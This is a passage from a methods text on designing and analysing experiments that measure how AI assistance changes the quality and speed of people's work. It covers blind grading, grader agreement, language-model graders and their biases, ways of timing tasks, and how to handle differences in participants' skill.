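| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
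| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, passing the tests made little difference. METR estimated that the four submissions that passed each needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original tasks took on average. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects and knew an AI had written the code. Both projects also have unusually strict standards.

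A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with several of these weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real programming problems with tests, which AI companies have used to compare models. Four maintainers of three projects in the collection reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

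To allow for that strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would still not have been accepted, and the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Both studies gave the agent a single attempt with no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Because the agents worked alone, the studies show the kind of fault that tests miss, but not how often people working with AI would leave such faults in.

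If reviewers accept only 68% of sound changes, using acceptance as the measure of quality will understate AI's effect. Suppose AI raises the share of sound changes from 60% to 80%, and reviewers also accept 10% of unsound ones. The accepted share then rises from 44.8% to 56.4%, so an effect of 20 percentage points looks like one of about 12. Asking reviewers for a graded judgement as well recovers some of the difference. METR's maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so many of their rejections concerned details.

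Benchmarks have since moved towards full review. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, combines tests with a rubric and gives a score of zero to any change that fails a blocking check. Experimenters can copy this by running the tests first and sending everything that passes to a reviewer with a checklist.

### Blind grading, step by step

Grading should be blind because graders who know that a memo's author had AI may mark it down for that, or up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends most of the following steps:

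1. Give every piece of work a random code. Someone who does no grading keeps the list that links codes to people and conditions.
2. Remove names, dates, file properties and editing history, and convert everything to the same file format. In code, also remove the author's name on each saved change and any line in which a coding tool credits itself.
3. Mix the two conditions in a random order, and use a different order for each grader. Someone who grows stricter during the afternoon will then be stricter with both conditions.
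4. Use outside graders, who did not design the tasks or meet the participants.
5. Train the graders on pilot work until they apply the criteria in the same way, and slip in a few pieces twice to see whether their standards drift.
6. Open the list only after all the scores are final.

The second step requires deciding what counts as part of the work. In the 2026 study, METR deleted leftover debugging files because nobody had told the agents to remove them. Participants in an experiment, however, are responsible for what they hand in. If a memo begins with a chatbot's "Here is your memo", the graders should see that line because a manager would, even though it reveals that the participant had AI.

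### What the writing itself gives away

These steps hide the label, but the text may still reveal the condition. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but thought experts could still sometimes tell where a deliverable came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Text that people write with some help from AI also carries traces of it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI for 210 students who had 35 minutes to learn about a topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Graders who didn't know which students could use AI rated the AI-allowed group's essays higher. Those essays were also about 7% longer, with shorter sentences and simpler words, and commercial detection software flagged more of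 their text as AI-generated. Only 69% of the students who could use AI did so, and only 16% used it to draft. If such light use leaves traces that software can find, a grader who reads 60 memos on the same two depots may well notice heavier use.

Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess the condition of each memo once the scores are final. A grader guessing by chance on 60 memos will usually get between 37% and 63% right, so 70% would mean that the blinding had partly failed. But if AI makes memos better and graders expect it to, they can guess correctly from quality alone, without noticing the style.

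Graders who correctly guess which memos were written with AI bias the comparison only if the guess changes their scores. To test this, a researcher can take some memos that people wrote with AI and tell a random half of the graders so, which requires no deception. Suppose the graders who are told give scores 0.4 points lower. If graders in the main experiment suspect AI in 70% of the assisted memos and 30% of the unassisted ones, suspicion lowers the measured AI effect by about 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16 points.

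Converting everything to plain text is a fine way to hide the traces when layout isn't part of the job. But the experts in GDPval particularly liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, so removing them would have changed the quality being measured. Rewriting everything in a neutral style is worse, because clear prose is much of what people hope to get from AI.

### Measuring grader agreement

If two graders give the same memo very different scores, the scores say little about the memo. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, measures agreement while allowing for chance:

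alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. In the example below, two graders score four memos on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Memo | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1 |
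| D | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference across every possible pair of the eight scores (2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5). There are 28 pairs, and their squared differences add up to 63, an average of 2.25. So alpha is 1 − 0.75 ÷ 2.25, or 0.67. This version suits scores with equal steps between them. For categories such as "accept" and "reject", a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0.

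Alpha depends on how much the memos differ, as well as on the graders. Suppose the scores had been 3 and 4, 3 and 3, 4 and 3, and 4 and 3. The graders again differ by one point on three memos out of four, but the expected disagreement is now only 0.54, and alpha falls to −0.40. The graders are as careful as before, but the memos are so alike that one-point errors outweigh the differences between them. A low alpha can therefore mean that the graders need training or that the task was so easy that it didn't separate good work from bad.

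*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to set a minimum and gives the example of 0.70 for the intraclass correlation. This coefficient, which is related to alpha, estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. The two graders above would narrowly miss 0.70 if the same threshold applied to alpha.

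### Why several graders are better than one

The average of several graders is more reliable than any one of them, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one grader's scores have a reliability of r = 0.5, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 0.75. A reliability of 0.5 means that a grader's errors vary as much as the true quality does. If both variances are 1, averaging three graders cuts the error variance to 1/3, and the reliability becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

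| Graders | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

More reliable grading reduces the number of participants an experiment needs, which is proportional to one divided by the reliability of the scores. Suppose the reliability is 0.5 with one grader per memo and 0.75 with three. An experiment that would need 100 participants with perfect grading then needs 200 with one grader and 133 with three. Whether the extra graders are worth it depends on what participants and gradings cost. If a participant costs $30 and each grading $10, both plans cost about $8,000. If a participant costs $100, the plan with one grader costs $22,000 and the plan with three costs about $17,300.

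The formula assumes that graders make independent mistakes. If all three prefer long memos, averaging their scores doesn't reduce that bias, and neither does adding graders who share it. Shared bias is the main worry about using language models to grade.

### Language models as graders

Model graders are cheap enough to score everything several times, and they now do much of the grading in AI research. Contractor and Reyes used both people and models. In *AI and the future of work*, the UK's AI Security Institute used models to grade a whole pilot and had people regrade a sample. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 across four tasks. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the experts' 71% agreement with one another. The team still recommends human experts, and marked 12 of the 220 tasks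 as ones the model couldn't grade.

A model's scores can agree closely with people's on most memos and still be biased toward one condition. Comparing the gap between model and human scores with and without AI can reveal this bias. Suppose a model's scores for all 60 memos show an AI effect of 1.1 points, and people also grade 20 randomly chosen memos from each condition. On those 40 memos, the model's scores show an effect of 1.0 points and the human scores show 0.5. The model's scores overstate the effect by 0.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. This correction works even if the model is biased, but it adds uncertainty because it rests on only 40 memos.

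One reason for such a gap may be that models prefer their own style. OpenAI's grader agreed less with the experts when it judged OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Strong deliverables are harder to judge, and the human experts also agreed less with each other about them. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement when it judged other companies' models, which suggests some self-preference. Artificial Analysis, however, checked the three models that grade its legal test for bias towards their own families and found very little.

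A model's preference for its own writing matters more in an experiment on AI assistance than in ranking models, because it directly biases the measured effect of the assistance. If participants use Claude and Claude grades the memos, only the assisted memos contain Claude's phrases. Claude may also misread a table while helping a participant, then misread it the same way while grading and pass the error. GPT-4, for instance, would have been a poor grader of Dell'Acqua and colleagues' brand case unless it was given the correct answer.

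The simplest precaution is to grade with models from companies whose tools the participants did not use. If participants choose their own tools, a panel of models from several companies is safer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version of Artificial Analysis' GDPval test had a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The current version uses three models from three companies and randomises which deliverable appears as A and which as B, in case judges favour a position. The instructions for Artificial Analysis' legal test also tell the judges to ignore any text in the work that addresses them, which is sensible wherever participants might guess that a model will do the marking.

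### The preference for longer text

Human and model graders can both mistake length for quality. Suppose AI lengthens memos from an average of 350 words to 450 without improving their content, and graders add half a point for every extra 100 words, whatever those words contain. The memos written with AI would then score half a point higher on average, even though the true quality is 4.0 points in both conditions.

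| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, words | 350 | 450 |
| True quality | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Score from graders | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The experiment shows an AI effect of 0.5 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, that is about the average benefit of AI that Vaccaro and colleagues found across nearly 2,000 comparisons. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment wrote only about 7% more, roughly 35 words, so the same bias toward longer text would raise their scores by less than 0.2 points.

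Adding length to the regression, so that it compares assisted and unassisted memos of the same length, is a mistake because AI use affects length. Suppose graders ignore length completely and the AI again adds only words. Half the participants are strong writers, whose memos deserve a 6, and half are weak writers, whose memos deserve a 4. Without AI, the strong writers produce 450 words and the weak writers 350. With AI, everyone produces 450.

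| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong writers | 450 words, score 6 | 450 words, score 6 |
| Weak writers | 350 words, score 4 | 450 words, score 4 |
| Average of everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Average of the 450-word memos | 6 | 5 |

Suppose AI has no effect on quality, and comparing the average scores of all memos finds none. Comparing only the 450-word memos gives an effect of −1, because the unassisted memos of that length all come from strong writers, while the assisted ones come from writers of all abilities. Controlling for length undoes the balance that random assignment created between the two groups.

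Controlling for length can also hide a real benefit, as adjusting for code length would have done in Becker and colleagues' trial. If AI prompts people to add 80 words giving the best argument against their recommendation, those words improve the work, and controlling for length can hide that improvement.

Setting a narrow word range in the brief prevents most of the bias toward longer memos. If lengths still differ, researchers can measure the bias. They take 20 memos from the pilot, add 100 words of repetition to a copy of each, and randomly decide which version each grader sees. If the padded copies score 0.3 points higher, and assisted memos in the main experiment are 100 words longer on average, the researchers subtract 0.3 from the estimated AI effect. This removes only the credit graders give for empty words and keeps any gain from participants having more to say.

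## Measuring time and combining it with quality

Researchers who study AI assistance measure time more often than anything else, but they do it in very different ways. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counts 84 uses of a time measure, half of them objective and half based on participants' perceptions. Even for task completion time, some papers gave minutes, others percentages, and others ratings on a scale or remarks from interviews. The review concludes that readers can usually compare these results by direction (faster or slower) but not by size. The type of measure may affect the direction too, since the papers reported positive effects more often when they relied on perceptions.

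### Four clocks

| Clock | What it records | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The minutes that participants write down after a task | People round, forget breaks and misremember |
| Time on page | The time from opening the task to submitting it | Includes phone calls and lunch |
| Active time | Periods of typing, clicking or scrolling | Misses reading, thinking and often work in another window |
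| Screen recording | Everything on the screen | Takes many hours to label, and some people dislike it |

Noy and Zhang measured time in three ways on the opening task of their writing experiment, which everyone did without AI. People reported taking 30 minutes on average, the page recorded 26, and active time was only 14. Comparing one study's active time with another's self-reports could therefore show a twofold difference unrelated to AI.

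Within a single experiment, an error that inflates times in both conditions by the same proportion doesn't affect the percentage change between them. Becker and colleagues checked this in their early-2025 trial, in which programmers reported how many minutes they had spent after each task. On the tasks that also had screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the programmers' own figures and 25% by the length of the recordings. The same programmers badly misjudged how much time AI had saved them, but to answer that they had to imagine the work without AI, which is much harder than reporting how long a task took.

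Errors in measuring active time are less likely to cancel between the two conditions, because AI changes the kind of work people do. Suppose a memo takes 20 minutes of typing and 10 of reading without AI, and 5 minutes of typing and 15 of reading with it. The true time falls 33%, from 30 minutes to 20. A clock that registers only typing shows a 75% fall, from 20 minutes to 5.

Errors also fail to cancel if the two conditions are timed in different ways. In *Dr. Claw*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own AI workspace for researchers on seven AI PhD students. The software logged start and end times for work done in the workspace. For work without AI and work with ordinary chatbots, the same students recalled tasks from the past month and estimated how long they had taken. Song and colleagues sorted all the times into broad bands of hours, days, weeks and months, and left out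 the time that models took to run during the experimental stage of the research.

Times with the workspace were shorter at all three stages: finding an idea, running experiments and writing up. At the last two stages, the p-value was 0.047 against both alternatives after correcting for three comparisons. That is the smallest value the test can produce with seven people, so everyone's times must have been shorter with the workspace. But this could also happen if the workspace saved no time and everyone remembered the earlier work as taking longer than it did. If people remember a 60-minute task as taking 75 minutes, the comparison shows a 20% saving that never happened. The work was also not randomly assigned to the tools. Song and colleagues list recall bias among the threats to their results and call the statistics exploratory. The study is a good reason to log both conditions live, even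 if only with a start button and a stop button.

### When the AI works and the person does something else

All four clocks work best when a person does one task at a time, but an AI agent can now work alone for half an hour while its user does something else. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of programmers who run several AI sessions at once, found that waiting for one agent usually prompted them to start another. Three participants spent 80% to 100% of their coding time running sessions in parallel. Another, who ran five or six sessions at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

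Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI. With an agent, the person spends 5 minutes writing instructions, the agent works for 40 minutes, and the person spends 10 minutes checking the result. The time the person spends on the task falls by 75%, to 15 minutes, but the time from start to finish falls by only 8%, to 55 minutes.

Suppose the person has three such tasks. They start three agents one after another, then check the results in the same order, and finish after 75 minutes.

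| Minutes for three tasks | Without AI | With three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 180 | 45 |
| Until all three are ready | 180 | 75 |
| Time from start to delivery, added up over the tasks | 180 | 180 |

The last row is the sum of the times measured separately for each task, and it shows no saving. With agents, the three tasks take 55, 60 and 65 minutes from start to delivery, but they overlap, so the sum counts many minutes two or three times.

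In METR's trial of late 2025, some programmers found it hard to report the time for a task because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. METR considers the times unreliable for people who used several agents at once. Overlap can also make working without AI look slower than it is. An unassisted task in the trial takes longer if the programmer does it while an agent runs and keeps stopping to answer the agent.

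METR measured attention instead when it analyzed staff transcripts. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. To avoid double counting, each window counted once, however many sessions the person was using. This method takes little effort, but it's crude. Someone who types one line and goes to lunch adds ten minutes, while someone who reads the agent's code for 25 minutes without sending a message may add none.

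The staff member with the largest time savings in that analysis had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR suspects that experiments understate what AI can do when people work on one task at a time, and suggests letting participants work on several at once or giving them larger tasks. One way to allow simultaneous work is to give each person a set of tasks and time the whole set, which in the example gives 75 minutes against 180.

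An employer paying wages cares mostly about attention, while a customer waiting for a repair cares about delivery. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes recording both human attention per accepted change and the delay until acceptance, and warns that coding time alone may suggest a dramatic speedup. It also proposes counting how often people switch between tasks, because 45 minutes of attention split into many short pieces may leave less time for other work than the total suggests.

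Some studies separate the two kinds of time. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026), which tested an agent that helps scientists analyse neutron measurements of crystals, timed the work from the first request to the final file and split it into user time and machine time. The total fell from 435 minutes in a manual reference run to about 87 with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) counted only human minutes. Security analysts reviewing reports of suspicious emails found up to 6.5 times as many truly malicious ones per minute with Microsoft's agent as without it. This measure makes sense if analysts are scarce, but it doesn't show how long a dangerous email waits before someone deals with it.

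### Why researchers analyse the logarithm

However they measure time, researchers usually analyse its logarithm, because AI is more likely to change times by a proportion than by a fixed number of minutes. On the log scale, a 30% saving is the same size on a 20-minute task as on a three-hour one.

Logarithms also reduce the influence of very long times. Suppose AI cuts everyone's time by 30%, but the assisted group happens to include someone who would have needed three hours without it. That person's time could raise the group's average enough to hide some of the saving, but it would have less influence on an average of logarithms.

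| | Times in minutes | Average | Average of the logs, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 | 33 | 31.3 |
| With AI | 14, 17.5, 21, 28, 126 | 41.3 | 28.3 |

Judging by the averages, AI makes people 25% slower. The analysis using logs correctly shows a saving, but its estimate of 10% is too small.

Researchers then calculate the confidence interval on the log scale and convert its ends into percentages, which makes the interval extend further above the estimate than below it. Becker and colleagues estimated a 19% slowdown, with an interval from 2% to 39%. In logs, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.33, with the estimate of 0.17 in the middle.

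Logs can overstate working time, for example when someone leaves a page open overnight. The researcher needs a rule for gaps without activity, written before seeing the data and applied to both conditions, such as counting no more than ten minutes of any gap. If the experiment measures time until delivery, the rule should count gaps in full when an AI agent is working.

### Points per minute in the UK pilot

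Researchers who have a score and a time for each person may want to divide one by the other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in a pilot published in February 2026. O*NET groups general work activities into four categories, and AISI's researchers chose the activity in each category that occurs in the most occupations. They then worked with outside experts to design one task for each activity, none of which needed specialist knowledge.

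They recruited 500 people through Prolific and randomly assigned the tasks, as well as whether people could use a language model released in early 2025. Everyone had a short tutorial on the platform. The results were:

| Task | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
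| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |
| All four | +25% | No clear change | +61% |

"No clear change" means that the difference was not statistically significant, so there may still have been one. If about equally many people did each task, gains of 22%, 23%, zero and zero would average only about 11%. For the overall gain to be 25%, the estimated gains on the other two tasks must average roughly 28%. AISI attributes the lack of a clear gain on the planning task to AI being weaker at open-ended strategic work, but the pilot may have been too small to detect a gain there.

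The pilot's largest headline number, a 61% gain in points per minute, also needs care because about half of it comes from a change in time that AISI could not distinguish from chance. If quality rose by 25% and points per minute by 61%, time must have fallen by about 22% (1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.78). In logs, the gain in points per minute is 0.48, of which 0.22 comes from quality and 0.25 from time (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding).

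The calculation is only approximate. The logarithm of points per minute equals the logarithm of points minus the logarithm of time, so the three results should fit together exactly if they cover the same people and use the same adjustments. But the published percentages are rounded, and people who scored zero may be missing from some of the analyses, because zero has no logarithm.

It's also surprising that a 22% saving was not significant among 500 people. If log times had a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and the groups were equal in size, the standard error would be 0.6 × √(2/250) ≈ 0.054, less than a quarter of the estimated effect. For the saving not to be significant, the standard deviation must have been at least about 1.4, which means that someone one standard deviation slower than the typical person took at least four times as long. Either the times were extremely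 noisy, which can happen when people work online and unobserved, or the implied 22% is wrong.

AISI found the reverse on the task of interpreting information, where the fall in time was statistically significant but the gain in quality was not. The 42% fall in time alone would raise points per minute by 72%, so the reported 102% rise implies a gain in quality of about 17%.

### Earnings per minute

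To compare consultants, data analysts and managers working with and without AI, Merali used pay instead of points and divided it by the minutes each person took. Work graded at least 2 out of 7 earned $15, and work graded at least 5 earned $30. Participants took 26 minutes per task on average. Most of them came from Prolific, after a screening that turned away about 90% of applicants.

| | Without AI | With AI | Reported change |
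|---|---|---|---|
| Base earnings per minute | $0.69 | $1.24 | +81% |
| Total earnings per minute, with bonus | $0.73 | $1.79 | +146% |
| Grade | 3.32 | 3.91 | +18% |

Merali calculates that 53% of the gain in total earnings per minute came from speed and 47% from quality. The gain was $1.58 per minute on analysis and writing tasks, but $0.34 on tasks that needed other tools or long documents, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet. The $0.34 gain could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two gains probably isn't (p = 0.043). Unlike the text chat used in the experiment, current agents can use such tools themselves.

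Merali also compared the 13 models with one another. Each year of progress in the models was associated with about 8% less time per task. On the analysis and writing tasks, people's grades stayed at about 4.3 regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. The strongest models averaged more than 6 without a person, so their users handed in worse work than the models produced alone.

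The earnings gains look less impressive beside the change in time. Among the paid submissions, the average time was 1,600 seconds without AI and 1,499 with it. This 6% fall could be due to chance, as could the adjusted estimate of 143 seconds. Average earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls because Merali calculated each person's rate and then averaged the rates. Suppose two people without AI each earn $15 for 30 minutes' work, or $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 50, for the same pay. The average time is still 30 minutes, but the rates are now $1.50 and $0.30 a minute, so the average rate is $0.90, or 80% higher.

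Dividing the group's total base pay by its total minutes avoids this. It gives about $0.56 per minute without AI and $0.60 with it, a rise of 7%.

The baseline also inflates the percentages. The $0.69 is the constant from a regression with separate terms for each profession and task, which normally describes one reference task, not the average person without AI. The plain average for the unassisted group was $0.98, so the $0.56 gain is a 57% increase, and the gain in total earnings is 79%, not 146%.

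These choices matter because Merali uses the 81% to project that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over the next decade. Changing only that figure to 57% lowers the projection to 16%, and changing it to 7% lowers the projection to 7%.

### Leaving out the failures

Merali's earnings figures cover only work graded 2 or more. The analysis of grades uses 479 submissions and the analysis of earnings 437, so 42 submissions, or 9%, dropped out. (This is hard to reconcile with Merali's statement that fewer than 5% received a zero or one.)

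Leaving out bad work selects people by an outcome that AI may affect. Suppose ten people work without AI, all take 30 minutes, and all pass. Their base earnings are $0.50 a minute. Of ten people with AI, seven pass after 20 minutes, earning $0.75 a minute, and three submit a wrong answer that the AI gave them. Dropping the three failures gives a 50% gain in earnings per minute from AI. Counting them as zero, which is what those people earned, gives an average of about $0.53 a minute with AI and a gain of only 5%.

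The bias can also run the other way. AI raised grades in Merali's experiment, so fewer assisted submissions may have failed, and leaving out the failures would then understate the benefit. Counting failed work as zero avoids the bias in either direction because it keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group.

### What a ratio can hide

Dividing quality by time can favor work that isn't good enough to use. Suppose a memo written without AI scores 60 points after 30 minutes, and one written with AI scores 50 points after 15. The AI-assisted memo earns 3.3 points per minute, 67% more than the 2 points per minute earned without AI. But if the manager needs a memo worth at least 55 points, the AI-assisted one is unusable.

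AISI states that its measure assumes every extra minute adds the same amount of quality, so 10 points in 5 minutes is as good as 20 points in 10. This may be true for sorting invoices, where two half-finished piles make one finished pile, but two mediocre memos do not make a good one. The first minutes of writing also tend to earn more points than the last, so people can get more points per minute by stopping early. Merali's pay scale values quality differently. A grade of 5 earns twice as much as a grade of 4, which earns no more than a grade of 2. Neither scale is wrong in general, but each depends on a judgement about what quality is worth.

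Psychologists have had the same problem for decades with tests in which people can answer faster by making more mistakes. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* (Vandierendonck, 2021) compared several ways of combining speed and accuracy, including dividing the share of correct answers by the average response time. That ratio stays the same when people hurry only if time and accuracy fall by the same proportion, so that someone who takes 20% less time also gets 20% fewer answers right. In simulations with more realistic trade-offs, every combined measure changed when the simulated people hurried. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* describes the inverse ratio, time divided by accuracy, as seemingly arbitrary because nobody can know whether time and accuracy count equally.

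Vandierendonck still found that the measures reliably detected the effect under study, because the simulated tests mixed both conditions in random order and hurrying affected them equally. Participants in AI experiments know when they have AI, and many will use it to finish sooner, so hurrying can't be assumed to affect both conditions equally.

Some researchers avoid the ratio by expressing quality and time in standard deviations and averaging them, as Lippens and Van der Linden plan to do. This still gives quality and time fixed weights. The result also depends on how much the people in the sample differ, so the same combined score can mean different things in two samples, a criticism Vandierendonck makes of a similar measure.

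### Alternatives to a ratio

| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and time, reported separately | What AI changed | No overall answer if work gets faster but worse |
| Time to an accepted result | How long people take to produce something usable | Needs a clear standard, and some people never reach it |
| Quality after a fixed time | How much better the work gets in the same hour | Doesn't show how much time AI saves |

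Reporting time and quality separately is enough when AI improves both, or improves one and leaves the other about the same. Studies that use a combined measure should also report the two separately, so that readers can see which one produced the gain.

Time to an accepted result measures how long it takes to produce work that meets the manager's standard. In the memo example, a reviewer would return the assisted memo, and its author might need another 10 minutes to bring it up to 55 points. The total would then be 25 minutes instead of 30, a saving of 17%. If the second reading also takes the reviewer 5 extra minutes, AI has saved the organisation no time. Becker and colleagues came close to this measure by including the time programmers spent on corrections after review. The measure suits programming best, because maintainers already decide whether to accept changes as part of their job.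 For memos, the researcher has to set the standard before the experiment and train reviewers to apply it equally to both conditions.

Fixing the time removes the choice between speed and quality. If everyone works on the memo for 30 minutes, a person with AI who reaches 50 points after 15 minutes has another 15 to improve it. The researcher then only has to compare quality, and agents working in the background don't complicate the measurement as long as their results arrive before the deadline. METR's eight-hour research task works this way. The method needs a task that people can keep improving, since an assisted memo that reaches full marks after ten minutes can't score any higher in the other twenty.

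## Differences in participants' skill

People differ in how well they do the work and in how well they use AI, and the two skills don't always go together. An experienced analyst may have used chatbots far less than a newcomer has.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to measure people's ability alone and their ability with AI separately. They re-analysed an experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for question difficulty, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.34. Among people who had answered six questions alone, it was 0.64. This large difference suggests that three questions are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but both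 results imply that many of the people who do best alone are not the best with AI.

### Measuring each kind of skill

| Measure | Kind of skill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline task without AI | Task | Takes up participants' time, and one task is a noisy measure |
| Screening test | Task | May test something other than the work itself |
| Years of experience | Task | Some people do a job for ten years without getting better at it |
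| Practice task with AI | AI | Shows the unassisted group a tool they must then do without |
| Questions about past AI use | AI | People misremember, and frequent use isn't the same as skill |
| Logs of AI use during the experiment | AI | Exist only for the assisted condition |

Heavy use in AI logs can mean that a person needs help, rather than that they are skilled with AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked staff by the customer ratings they had received before getting an AI tool. The weakest fifth used the tool at a rate of 39.3%, and the strongest fifth at 18.3%. Treating heavy use as skill with AI would have ranked many of the weakest staff as the most skilled.

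Logs are better for describing how people work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports that more and less educated participants both sent the assistant about three messages, but the more educated gave more specific instructions and were less likely to paste its text unchanged. Such measures accounted for about half the variation in scores among people who used the assistant. This is an association, because participants were not randomly assigned to write good instructions.

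Questionnaires can mix skill at the task with skill at using AI. The expertise scale that Ma and colleagues used for their data science task averages 28 answers, a quarter of which concern how often people do this work with AI. People who scored high on the scale also tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51). A researcher who wants to know whether experts gain more from AI than novices should leave such questions out of the expertise score and report them separately. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a programming experiment, estimates the effect separately for habitual AI users, which is reasonable as long as readers don't treat habitual use as a measure of skill.

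### Balancing skill between the conditions

Random assignment balances skill on average, but the groups in a small study can still differ by chance. Suppose a study has ten strong writers whose memos deserve a 6 and ten weak writers whose memos deserve a 4. If a researcher randomly picks ten of the 20 to use AI, there is an 18% chance that one condition ends up with at least seven of the strong writers. With a split of seven to three, the two groups average 5.4 and 4.6, so AI seems to change quality by 0.8 points even if it has no effect. With 200 people, a split that uneven almost never happens.

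Randomising within bands of skill, known as stratified randomisation, prevents this. If the scores of equally skilled writers have a standard deviation of 1, stratifying lowers the standard error in this example from 0.63 to 0.45. The analysis also needs a term for skill band, or the confidence interval will be as wide as it would be without stratification.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, grouped consultants at Boston Consulting Group by gender, location, role, coding skill, degree and experience of coding with ChatGPT. Two genders, two roles, three degrees and three levels of coding skill alone make 36 combinations. That is manageable with nearly 1,000 people, but in a study of 60, most combinations would contain one person or nobody. A small study should group people by the one or two characteristics that best predict the result, usually a baseline score.

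It also helps to assign people as late as possible, because grouping balances the people on the list, who may differ from those who turn up. Wiles and colleagues assigned people after a registration survey, and only 573 went on to start the experiment.

If an imbalance remains, the researcher can adjust for it, but the result depends on the method. Suppose AI has no effect, the assisted group scored 0.8 points higher on the baseline task, and the correlation between baseline and main scores is 0.5. Part of that lead was luck on the day, so we should expect the assisted group to be only 0.4 points ahead on the main task.

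| Analysis | AI effect it shows when the true effect is zero |
|---|---|
| Compare the main scores | +0.4 |
| Subtract each person's baseline score first | −0.4 |
| Use the baseline score as a predictor in a regression | 0 |

Subtracting the baseline removes the whole 0.8, twice as much as it should. Scientifically Sound's *Adjusting for differences at baseline in controlled trials* (2016) likewise explains that change scores do not remove an imbalance in medical trials, because people who start low tend to improve more anyway.

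### Who gains most?

In the education experiment, 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 each read a short report and an email from an imaginary boss, then wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that already had the report.

| Average score, in standard deviations | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
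|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

AI closed three-quarters of the gap in quality between less and more educated participants, but the standard error of the narrowing is 0.12, so the data are consistent with AI closing anything from about a third of the gap to all of it. The gap in time taken did not narrow. Less educated participants saved about one minute and more educated participants about one and a half, a difference that could be due to chance.

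A language model, GPT-5-mini, did the main grading, so the researchers had others grade answers too. Two economics students, who did not know that some participants had AI, graded a tenth of the answers by hand, and their scores correlated with the model's at above 0.9. An outside researcher then graded the answers in three other ways without seeing the detailed rubric. One of these used pairwise comparisons, and its results correlated with the original scores at 0.78. The gap narrowed significantly every time.

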